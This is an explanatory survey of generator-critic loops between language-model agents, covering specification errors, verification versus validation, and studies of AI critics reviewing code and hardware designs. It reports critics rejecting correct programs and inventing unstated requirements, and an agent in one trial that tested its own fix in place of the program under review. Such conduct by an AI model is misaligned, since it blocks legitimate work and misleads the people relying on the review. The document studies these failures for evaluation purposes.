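# Generator-critic loops between language-model agents: which specification errors they catch and which they miss

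## The loop, its parts and the errors it is meant to catch

A generator-critic loop gives different jobs to two language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Each model acts as an agent, meaning that it has instructions for one role and often has tools, such as web search or a way to run code. The generator produces a piece of work, such as a computer program, a report or the input file for an engineering simulation. The critic compares that work with a specification, a written statement of what the work must do, and sends back a verdict with comments. The generator revises the work and the critic checks it again, until the critic approves or the loop reaches a fixed number of attempts.

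The generator-critic loop has several names, and the critic is also called a reviewer, evaluator, validator, verifier or checker. Anthropic's short guide *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes a workflow in which one model call writes a response and another evaluates it. The guide recommends this workflow when the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the model's responses.

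Such loops are now part of much larger systems. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, built at Microsoft Research, that writes months of fictional office email, with questions and reference answers, for testing question-answering systems. Each stage ends with validation checks, some of them ordinary programs and others language models, and the pipeline also contains loops of critique and revision. These took substantial effort to design, and Sutradhar and colleagues considered them essential because even the best current models kept making mistakes in following instructions. One project description, for example, mentioned events that were still in its future.

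In a generator-critic loop, the user's intent is everything the user wants, whether or not it is written down. The specification is the part that is written down, and the work is what the generator delivers. A specification error is any mismatch among these three, including a fault in the specification itself.

### One job, round by round

In an invented example, a car park operator wants a function that takes the length of a stay and returns the fee. The specification is one line: "first 30 minutes free, then 2 pounds per hour or part of an hour, at most 10 pounds a day".

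The generator receives that line and writes a draft. Suppose the draft handles the free half hour and the hourly rate but omits the daily maximum. The critic receives the same line and the draft, checks each clause, and finds no code for the 10-pound maximum. It returns the verdict "revise" and explains that the draft charges 16 pounds for an eight-hour stay, where the specification allows 10. The generator then receives the specification, its own draft and the feedback, and writes a second draft that includes a maximum. The critic checks the whole function again and approves it, and the loop returns the second draft.

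That took two rounds, a round being one pass of generating or revising followed by one check. Had the critic kept objecting, the loop would have run into its round limit and stopped without approval. (When it ought to stop is a separate problem, for a later section.) In compact form, with G for the generator and C for the critic:

```
draft 1                  = G(specification)
verdict t, feedback t    = C(specification, draft t)
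draft t+1                = G(specification, draft 1, feedback 1, ..., draft t, feedback t)
```

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) set out nearly this pattern in *Self-Refine*, with a single model in both roles. They kept every earlier draft and comment in the generator's input so that the model would not repeat its mistakes. They also required feedback to name the spot in the draft that needed changing and propose a concrete change. Such specific feedback helped much more on some tasks than on others. When the task was to rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it revised without feedback. When the task was to make code run faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

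Those three lines don't include the user's intent. Both agents work from the specification, so anything the operator wanted but didn't write down gets into the function only if one of the agents guesses it.

### Reading, running and fixed tests

The critic in the car-park example read the code, reasoned about what eight hours would cost, and gave an opinion without running anything. A critic with tools would call the function with 480 minutes, get 16 back, and quote that number in its feedback. It would still decide for itself which lengths of stay to test and whether the results were acceptable.

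A fixed program involves no such choices. A test suite is a list of inputs with the outputs they must produce, and it gives a draft the same result each time if the draft is deterministic. A draft without the maximum will fail if the list contains the pair "480 minutes, 10 pounds", but will pass every time if the person who wrote the list never thought of a long stay. That person had to derive the list from the specification and was as likely to misread it as anyone else.

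Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort critics somewhat differently. They list a model that critiques its own output under a second prompt, a separate model, and a critique that relies on a tool such as a test suite, a calculator or a linter (a program that flags suspect code). They also divide the designs by how they end. The first kind stops when the critic judges the quality good enough, which they say takes one or two critiques in practice. The second runs until an external check passes, and they use the word "loop" only for this kind.

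Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, uses the word for both and ranks the checks in five levels. The top level is deterministic checks, such as a comparison with an exact expected output. The second is rules about the text, such as a required format, and the third is evidence from the field, which is sound but slow to arrive. The fourth is a model that scores the work against a rubric, and the fifth is a person who signs it off. Macedo read fifty loops in a public catalogue for coding agents and noted which level each mainly relied on. Half relied on deterministic checks, another fifth on rules, 22 percent on a model as judge, and one loop on a human. The catalogue covers coding, where tests take little effort. Model judges would probably make up a larger share in work such as report writing, for which nobody can write a test suite.

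The levels matter because verdicts from different sources look much the same. Work can get through because a model read the code and approved it or because the code passed a test, and Macedo warns designers not to treat a model's approval as if it were a test result. Where a model must judge, Macedo wants it to be a different model from the one that did the work.

### The experiments of 2023

The early studies used models that are now several generations old, and they are of interest today mainly for how they set up the problem. *Self-Refine*, from March 2023, tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for at most four rounds each. The gains were uneven. When the task was to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, the share of concepts GPT-4 covered rose from 15 to 45 percent. Madaan and colleagues thought this task benefited because a first attempt has many chances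 to leave a concept out. On school mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, so the generator had little to act on. With an outside signal that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) supplied such signals through tools. Its critic looked up factual answers with Google, ran mathematical programs in a Python interpreter, and scored text for toxicity with an online service. The loop ended when the critic judged the answer correct, when the rounds ran out or, in the experiments, when the answer stopped changing. Gou and colleagues also tested the method without the tools, leaving the rest unchanged. ChatGPT's question-answering score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose by 7.7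 points with the search engine and 2.3 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained nothing without the search engine. Revision with the toxicity-scoring service cut ChatGPT's probability of producing toxic text from 0.192 to 0.040, while revision without it raised the probability to 0.223.

Tools did not help everywhere. On one of the three mathematics sets, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points both with and without the interpreter. A program can compute the wrong thing without causing an interpreter error.

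*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) is still cited against generator-critic loops. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell much further, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent in the first round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer seems to have pushed it towards one of them.

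The same paper explains why some earlier reports had been so favourable. Several had used an oracle, an independent check on whether work is right. In those studies the oracle was the answer key, and the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched it, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure, GPT-4 improved from 95.5 to 97.5 percent, but anyone who has the answer key does not need the model. They concluded that the loop failed without the key because the models could not properly tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

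Huang and colleagues also re-examined the task with the 30 concepts. In *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt had contained fuller instructions than the first-draft prompt. When they moved those instructions into the first-draft prompt, first drafts alone covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, compared with 67.0 percent for the original loop with all its revisions. Adding the loop lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. So at least part of the apparent benefit of criticism came from a better specification, which the model had received only after its first draft.

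These results concern a model reviewing its own reasoning with no other information. A critic that checks a draft against a written list of requirements has an easier task. Models have also changed a great deal since these results, and later sections report how current ones perform.

### Why a second agent should help at all

Huang and colleagues make the sceptic's case by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. People who build these loops have two replies, and the design depends on both.

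One reply is that checking is easier than producing. To write a sentence with 30 concepts in it, the generator has to fit them all together, while the critic only has to check that each one appears. To check the daily maximum in the parking function, the critic needs only one long stay and one multiplication. The reply is weaker when the only way to check a result is to work it out again, as with many mathematics problems. *Self-Refine* fits this pattern, since it reports a large gain on the concept task and almost none on mathematics. How much easier checking is also depends on the requirement, since "at most 10 pounds a day" is easy to check but "the fee must be fair to regular customers" is as hard to check as it is to satisfy.

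The other reply is that a separate checker is less lenient. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes building complete applications with a generator agent and an evaluator agent at Anthropic. Agents that graded their own output tended to be overconfident and to overlook mediocre work, especially in matters of taste such as visual design. Rajasekaran found that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work". This is an engineer's experience with one family of models, without a controlled comparison, though it agrees with Macedo's advice. Separation also has a limit, because two agents that run on the same underlying model may well misread the same clause in the same way.

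### Five errors in one parking tariff

The parking function can go wrong in different ways that all charge a driver the wrong fee, but a checker would have to compare different things to notice each one. In the table, the operator's intent includes two rules that the one-line specification does not settle: paid hours start when the free half hour ends, and the fee for a car left overnight is a flat 15 pounds.

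| Error | What went wrong | Stay that exposes it | Function charges | Operator wants | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The function bills paid time by the minute | 45 minutes | £0.50 | £2 | Work with specification |
| Stated omission | The function has no daily maximum | 8 hours | £16 | £10 | Work with specification |
| Boundary-case mistake | Only stays shorter than 30 minutes are free | Exactly 30 minutes | £2 | £0 | Work with specification |
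| Ambiguity | The function counts the free half hour as part of the first paid hour | 75 minutes | £4 | £2 | Specification with intent |
| Unstated omission | Nobody mentioned overnight stays | 6 p.m. to 10 a.m. | £10 | £15 | Specification with intent |

A contradiction is the simplest case. The specification includes the words "or part of an hour", the code does something else, and a critic can see the conflict by comparing the two. With a stated omission, the specification includes a requirement that no code implements. To find it, the critic has to go through the specification and look for the code that implements each clause. Checking the code line by line would miss the omission, because every line that is there is correct.

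Boundary cases are inputs at the edge of a rule's range, such as zero, an empty list, the largest number allowed or, here, the thirtieth minute. The specification settles this case, since a stay of exactly 30 minutes falls wholly within the first 30 minutes and should be free. But the faulty function gives the correct fee at 29 minutes and at 31, so a critic that tries only a few ordinary stays will see nothing wrong. A critic that reads the code has to notice that "<" should be "<=". The critic is still comparing the work with the specification, but catching this error takes more care than catching the missing maximum.

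The ambiguity is a different kind of error, because both readings fit the sentence. If the paid hours begin after the free half hour, a stay of m minutes (for m above 30) costs 2 pounds for every started hour in m − 30. If the free half hour is part of the first hour, it costs 2 pounds for every started hour in m. The two formulas agree up to 60 minutes, differ from 61 to 90, agree again from 91 to 120, and continue to alternate until both reach the maximum. A critic that shares the generator's reading will approve the function, while a critic with the other reading will reject it even though it fits the text equally well. Even a careful comparison of the function with the sentence can't settle which reading is right, because only the operator knows which one was intended.

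The specification doesn't mention the overnight fee, so the function meets every clause and still charges 5 pounds too little. A critic may raise the point if it has seen enough parking tariffs to know that many have an overnight rate, but it would be guessing at the intent and could not know the amount. An omission like this is sometimes hard to distinguish from an ambiguity like the one in the previous case. If the operator had only wanted the 10-pound maximum to restart at midnight, the words "a day" would have given an attentive reader a reason to ask whether they meant a calendar day or 24 hours.

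Specifications in ordinary prose are prone to both ambiguity and omissions. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, observed that free-form specifications take almost no training to write or read, but that their ambiguity and poor organisation lead to incompleteness, inconsistency and misunderstanding. A precise mathematical specification removes nearly all the ambiguity but takes much more time and expertise, and it can still omit a requirement nobody thought of, such as an overnight fee. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, concedes that one cannot be entirely sure a specification is complete, and offers a partial test from the theory of data types.

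### Verification and validation

Engineers call these comparisons verification and validation. Verification compares a product with its requirements, and validation compares it with what people need it for. *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as proof that the product can meet each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation as proof that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment and meets the customer's expectations. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits a shorter version to Barry Boehm in 1984. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?", and for verification it is "am I building the product right?"

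People can check a specification as well as the product built from it, so Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems-engineering symposium, posed four questions where the handbook has two. Two are the familiar questions of whether the product satisfies the requirements and whether it satisfies the customer when representative operators use it in a representative setting. The other two are about the requirements. Verifying them means checking whether they meet basic standards of quality, such as being correct and complete, and validating them means checking whether they represent what the customer needs.

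A critic that has the specification and a draft can verify the product. It can also do much of the work of verifying the requirements, since conflicts between clauses and clauses with two readings are visible in the text alone. For example, it could report that the parking tariff leaves the start of the first paid hour unclear. But it cannot validate the requirements from the text, because that takes the operator or some other record of what the operator wants.

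Large organisations run into the same gap with human checkers. NASA's *Product Validation*, another chapter of the handbook, describes systems that pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to delay, rework and awkward compromises. The chapter's main remedies are to describe early how people will operate the system and to keep talking to them during design. For software, NASA's *SWE-055* lists checks on the requirements themselves, including checks for completeness, consistency and ambiguity, and asks engineers to confirm implied requirements, such as one step having to come before another. Its cautionary example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. The interface documentation called for metric units, but a ground software file supplied English units, as the requirements specified, so a checker who had only the requirements would have found no error in the file.

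Boehm argued in 1979 that an engineer's job includes helping to develop a suitable specification, not just writing a program that satisfies whatever specification they are given. A basic generator-critic loop leaves developing that specification to the user.

### When the verdict is wrong

A critic can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, it approves wrong work, such as the function that charges 2 pounds for exactly 30 minutes. In a false rejection, which some papers call a false negative, it rejects correct work. For example, a draft of the parking function might give free parking only to stays "shorter than 30 minutes" and charge all others 2 pounds for each hour started after the thirtieth minute. A critic that only reads the condition might reject the draft, because it looks like the boundary-case mistake from the table. Running the function at exactly 30 minutes would show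 that it correctly charges nothing, since no further hour has started.

A false acceptance ends the loop and releases faulty work as approved. After a false rejection, the loop runs another round, and the generator now has instructions to change something that was right. If the change breaks what worked before, the revision is called a regression.

Whether a verdict counts as false also depends on the oracle. Suppose a critic approves the parking function that has no overnight fee. The approval counts as correct if the oracle is a test suite derived from the one-line specification, but as a false acceptance if the oracle is the operator, who considers the function wrong. The critic error rates in the next section therefore mean little unless we know whether the researchers judged the work against the written requirements or against what somebody wanted.

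### Two meanings of "boundary"

A boundary case is an input at the edge of a rule's range, like the thirtieth minute. Engineers who run simulations also use "boundary" for the physical conditions that a simulation imposes at the edges of the modelled object, such as the supports that hold a beam, the load on its end or the air that flows into a duct. NASA lists incorrect or inappropriate boundary conditions among the reasons a validation that relies on modelling can fail.

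A slender beam with both ends clamped sags one fifth as far under an evenly spread load as the same beam on simple supports, and the software will compute either without reporting an error. If the specification says "simply supported" and the generator clamps the ends, a critic can find the contradiction by comparing the model with the specification. But if the specification gives the beam's length, material and load and omits how its ends are held, the clamped beam does not contradict it.

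## Checking work against stated requirements

A critic's job is simplest when the specification is complete and the work is short enough to trace by hand. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five language models on this kind of task and found that the models rejected a large share of correct programs.

Jin and Chen drew more than 700 short programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs. Each task paired a written requirement with one correct program and one faulty one, so they could count false rejections and false acceptances on the same tasks. The models saw one program at a time and could not run it. A verdict-only prompt asked for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. Another prompt also asked for an explanation, and an explain-and-fix prompt asked for a verdict, the reason for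 any "no", and then a corrected program.

The models rejected correct programs most often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, later averaged Jin and Chen's results over models and benchmarks. False rejection rose from 41.9 percent with the verdict-only prompt to 60.7 percent with the longer one, while false acceptance fell from 11.5 to 7.9 percent. GPT-4o changed most. On MBPP, it rejected 35.9 percent of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 87.9 percent with the longer one, so in a loop it would have sent most correct drafts back for changes.

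Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for these rejections. Almost half were claims of a flaw in the program's logic, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14 percent were based on a requirement the text did not contain, 13 percent on an alleged boundary mistake, such as "<" where "<=" belonged, and 12 percent on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. This classification assumes that the rejected programs were correct, and Farrag's replication casts doubt on that.

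### A replication with checked labels

In November 2026 Farrag repeated the study with one model from each of six vendors: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the small "Flash" versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and MiMo V2.6. He kept the original programs and prompts and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Before the main run he checked the accuracy of the labels marking each program as correct or faulty.

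For each task, the released test code for MBPP defined a function containing three assertions, which stop a program with an error if a condition is false. The code never called that function, so the assertions never ran, and every program that loaded passed, including all 533 correct ones and 252 faulty ones. When Farrag added the missing call, 507 of the correct programs passed and none of the faulty ones did.

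MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, and each correct program appeared in about six pairs on average. Eight programs labeled correct failed stronger tests, and the original scoring counted them 46 times in total. Of the 528 faulty programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, although the prompt instructed the models to ignore indentation. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them were identical to a correct program. If a critic had followed its instructions and accepted one of these, the scoring would have counted a false acceptance.

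Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests he could find and kept those whose label agreed with the result. That left 1,036 programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. The six critics accepted 1.0 percent of the faulty programs with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8 percent with the explain-and-fix prompt. They rejected 10.6 percent of the correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 16.0 percent with the explain-and-fix prompt. The critics differed widely in strictness. With the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9 percent of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8 percent.

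Farrag decided in advance that an increase of five percentage points in false rejection would be large enough to matter in choosing a prompt. The measured increase on the audited labels was 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.0 to 6.7, so he could not tell whether the true increase reached five points. False rejection rose for all six models.

### Correct programs with real defects

Some programs that passed the strongest public tests were still defective. After the main run, Farrag examined the 135 "correct" programs that at least one critic had rejected when given the explain-and-fix prompt, looking for inputs that the requirement allowed but the program handled wrongly. He found real defects in 77 programs and found no defect in 23. Most of the others involved a point the requirement left open, which is a fault in the specification. Together with his other checks, this brought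 the number of defective programs to 79, nearly a fifth of those the audit had passed as correct.

Many of the defects were boundary cases. In the last large batch of 39 defective programs, 22 failed only at a numeric limit, and 28 were Java translations, many of which had faults specific to Java. An ordinary Java integer, for example, cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding one to that value gives a large negative number. A direct translation from Python, whose integers have no such limit, can therefore work on all everyday inputs but fail on a very large one. Other programs failed on negative or fractional arguments, text with unusual characters, or lists with repeated values.

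In 29 of those 39 cases, a critic that rejected the program had named the actual defect. So current models can find boundary-case faults by reading alone, including faults that the benchmark's tests had missed. It is less clear how often they do, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that some critic had already rejected. He would have missed most boundary defects in programs that all six critics accepted, though he did find one such Java program. Some of the boundary complaints that Jin and Chen classed as imaginary were probably justified too.

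Farrag then scored the critics' original answers against the adjudicated labels, which he had corrected by comparison with the written requirements. The table shows the share of correct programs that the critics rejected under each scoring method. The "numeric limits" row treats a program as correct if it fails only at such a limit, on the view that a reasonable user might not care.

| Critics and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
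|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels, numeric limits excused | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop is between the first two rows, which use the same labels. Newer models probably account for much of it, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed, and Farrag could not separate their effects. The remaining drop comes largely from better labels, although the audited row also adds the Java programs and a stricter way of reading verdicts. The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low, since accepted programs with undiscovered defects would still count as correct acceptances.

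Even a low rate of false rejection can produce many false alarms when most of the work is good. Suppose a share p of drafts is faulty, and a critic rejects a share r of correct drafts and accepts a share a of faulty ones. The share of its rejections that fall on correct drafts is then

```
(1 − p) r / [ (1 − p) r + p (1 − a) ]
```

With Farrag's adjudicated rates for the explain-and-fix prompt (r = 0.059, a = 0.008), about 35 percent of rejections would be false if one draft in ten were faulty, and about 12 percent if three in ten were. In a loop, the share of faulty drafts, p, should fall as revisions remove faults. If it fell to one in fifty, about 74 percent of the same critic's rejections would be false.

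### Explanations, fixes and test runs

Farrag's critics gave good feedback when the program was faulty. Model judges found that 99.5 percent of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect. Farrag ran the proposed fixes, and 93.1 percent passed the tests for the task. Only 85.1 percent passed on the two strongest test suites, so some of the apparent success came from weak tests.

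Of 406 proposed fixes to programs that the audit had labelled correct, 17.5 percent failed the tests or did not run. Some broke the program in simple ways, such as renaming a method or importing an unavailable package. After Farrag removed the programs with real defects, 121 fixes remained, of which 28.9 percent did harm (interval 14.1 to 43.7 percent). The section on revision discusses how such damage accumulates over several rounds.

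Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses the critic's own fix to catch false rejections. It generates extra inputs and runs both the original program and the fix on them. If the two always give the same output, the filter treats the fix as having changed nothing and overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the fix fails tests that the original passes. In their study, the filter cut the false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8 to 16.3 percent.

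In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, lowering the false rejection rate from 12.5 to 8.6 percent. In 82 of the rejections left standing, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs, and in 64 of these the requirement allowed the input on which they differed. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of the 64 cases and the original program's in two, so the filter was exposing errors in the benchmark.

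Farrag ran the program on the examples printed in each requirement and showed the critic the actual and expected outputs, but this did little to reduce false rejection under the explain-and-fix prompt. The rate fell by only 1.5 points on the audited labels, and the 0.4-point change on the adjudicated labels was too small to distinguish from zero. Examples in a requirement usually show ordinary inputs, and many of the disputes concerned unusual ones, so the test results may have had little bearing on the critic's objection.

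A critic that can choose its own tests may do better, but only if it runs the program it is reviewing. In a smaller trial, Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, the audited HumanEval programs and permission to execute code. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs and rejected 18.2 percent of the 143 correct ones. It executed commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program under review with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run therefore showed that the fix worked but did not test whether the original had the alleged fault.

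Stronger models may need less help of this kind. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 percent of the audited correct programs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6 percent.

### Hardware code

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found a similar pattern in hardware design. Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a design that looks right may still fail because a signal arrives one clock cycle late or a number has too few bits. Mahmud collected 114 specifications, each with a correct and a faulty module, and used simulation to confirm which was which. Most of the faulty modules were real failures of code-writing models. Twelve models then judged the modules one at a time, without a simulator.

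Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 26.3 percent. False rejection rates ranged from 1.8 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. The prompt included a warning not to assume that syntactically valid code was functionally correct, which may have made some models more likely to reject code.

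Farrag also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, which rejected 10.8 percent of audited correct programs with the verdict-only prompt. The tasks and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the gap probably comes from the defective programs still labelled correct in Farrag's audited set.

Mahmud's labels needed correcting too. Six modules labeled faulty had sound logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. They accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances until Mahmud removed them. In the final set, the only module that all 12 models misjudged was labeled correct, but it conflicted with its specification at one point, and the models had read the specification accurately.

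The other false rejections had three common causes. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, for instance by assuming a shifted number would lose its upper bits when the language would keep them. Some invented requirements about timing or the style of the reset signal, much as Jin and Chen's models had added unstated constraints. Others objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

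Whether the critic gave its verdict before or after its reasoning mattered a good deal for the weaker models. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module and then worked out that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. A language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot change it.

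When the format put the reason before the verdict and asked for a step-by-step trace, GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8 to 19.3 percent, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. Asking for the trace while leaving the verdict first did not help. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. Jin and Chen's explain-and-fix prompt also asked for the verdict first, which may be one reason asking for an explanation did not make the verdicts more accurate.

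Voting among repeated answers from the same model did not help either. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, and all five answers agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the modules. Most errors were systematic, so the model repeated them each time.

### Planted bugs and wrong reasons

Researchers often make faulty programs by changing one operator or number in a correct one. Mahmud compared such synthetic bugs with real ones on the same 42 designs. Over all 12 models, critics missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests that a synthetic bug shows up as a single odd token in otherwise sound code, while a bug written by a model sits in code that the model generated to look right.

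This comparison matters for the 1 percent figure in Farrag's study because many of his faulty programs also contained planted defects. In a loop, the critic reviews drafts that contain the generator's own mistakes, and it would probably miss more of those. The false rejection rate was nearly the same for both types of bug (22 and 21 percent), as expected, since both tests used the same correct modules.

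A count of correct verdicts can also overstate a critic's ability, because a critic can reject a faulty program for a false reason. Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections. About 94 percent named the real defect, but 50 cited a defect that two model judges considered nonexistent, and a human check confirmed 48 of those 50 judgments. For instance, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with the wrong kind of reset, but their explanations cited legal syntax as the defect and omitted the reset.

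A critic that rejects most programs will catch most faulty ones, whether or not it can identify their defects. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41 percent. A benchmark that scores only verdicts doesn't measure this gap, but it matters in a loop because feedback that misidentifies a defect could leave it in place.

### From short functions to whole projects

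Farrag's programs were short, self-contained functions, and Mahmud's modules ran from 6 to 134 lines. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested critics on much larger tasks that still came with a full written request. They drew the tasks from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The requests averaged about 600 words, and the original developers' changes averaged about 400 lines. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and three different models checked that the requests covered what the tests checked. The tests stayed hidden and served as the oracle.

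Ten coding models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same author model had written for the same request. The critics gave the right verdict 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven critics, from the Claude, GLM and Kimi families, accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones. No model scored above 0.15 on Youden's index, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

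These models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at least as capable as Farrag's. The work was harder to judge for several reasons. A critic can trace a ten-line function completely but has to choose where to look in a 400-line change. Coding agents also usually submit their work only after their own tests pass, so the mistakes in the wrong implementations had usually escaped one check already. In the runs that produced those implementations, the most common cause of failure for nearly every model was damage to behaviour that the request did not cover. A critic that checks the work against each clause of the request has no clause to compare such damage with.

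Unclear requests may explain part of the result. No human had reviewed them, and a hidden test may have checked for something the text did not make clear. But the same author had satisfied each request in another attempt, so none of them can have been too incomplete to satisfy.

In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model wrote a patch for a GitHub issue from a real project, a model from another provider reviewed it, and the first model decided which comments to act on. Of the 48 planned runs, 40 finished, and the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. The study covered only 12 issues, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

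### Reviews of real pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that others can review before it becomes part of the code. It usually comes with a title and a short description rather than a complete specification. Researchers who study such reviews therefore tend to test instead whether the critic finds a bug that people have already found.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, assembled 1,000 such tasks from open-source projects and 800 from two large repositories at one company. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and the other half came to light afterwards. The critics could explore the repository but were not told that it contained a bug. The best critic, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9 percent of the open-source tasks.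 The rate was 79.6 percent for bugs that reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 percent for those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7 percent overall.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a much lower ceiling in *CR-Bench-v2*, where critics found at most about one-third of the known defects in 174 pull requests. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of models and bugs. The strongest critics in *CR-Bench-v2* used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and the defects had all survived the original review. GPT-5 mini performed almost the same in both studies, finding 33.7 percent of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' set and 33.4 percent of the bugs discovered after merging in Yang and colleagues' set.

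Neither figure measures how many of the other comments are worth reading. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and at most one was needed for the review to count as a success. Yang and colleagues did not assess the rest. Pereira and colleagues did, counting a comment as useful if it identified the known defect or made another constructive suggestion, including one about style. A critic can evidently make sensible comments about a change and still miss its most important fault. By this measure, 78.0 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects.

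The usefulness score is less reliable than the detection rate. Three language models judged the comments and disagreed about how many were useful. Human experts also had trouble agreeing. On a sample of 60 comments, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

Asking for more comments can add noise. The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reported that critics designed to find every hidden issue produced many spurious findings. In the second version, letting the critic revise its own review improved detection and usefulness for all four models. Yang and colleagues found that a prompt asking for thorough coverage helped most of their models with little downside, because the models were good at putting the important findings first.

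The bugs that people have fixed are also an incomplete list of the bugs in a repository. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole repositories, and their findings agreed with one another but not with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed. Some of the unmatched findings may be real bugs that nobody has reported, so a detection rate based on fixed bugs can underrate a critic. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that these bugs are real, because the models may make the same mistakes.

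Loops add a further difficulty because the code changes between reviews. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested critics on pull requests that went through several rounds of discussion and revision. The two existing review systems they tried found few of the defects whose evidence emerged over those rounds.

In Yang and colleagues' records, the critic opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on that file in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. This suggests that when the critic missed a bug, it had usually found the right place but misjudged what it saw. Running code made up about 8 percent of the critics' steps. Claude Opus 5 was the only critic to find some of the bugs, and it found a few of those by running the program.

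Some critics also treated a statement of what the code should do as evidence that it did so. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the description and a comment in the code both stated the intended behaviour. The code did something else, and every model approved it, even though the critics had both the requirement and the code that contradicted it.

Other bugs could not be found from the change alone. On the company's repositories, detection fell by as much as 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap in detection. Finding the other bugs often required knowing how other parts of the system behaved or what the project expected of them, which neither the change nor its description explained.

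## Faults in the specification itself

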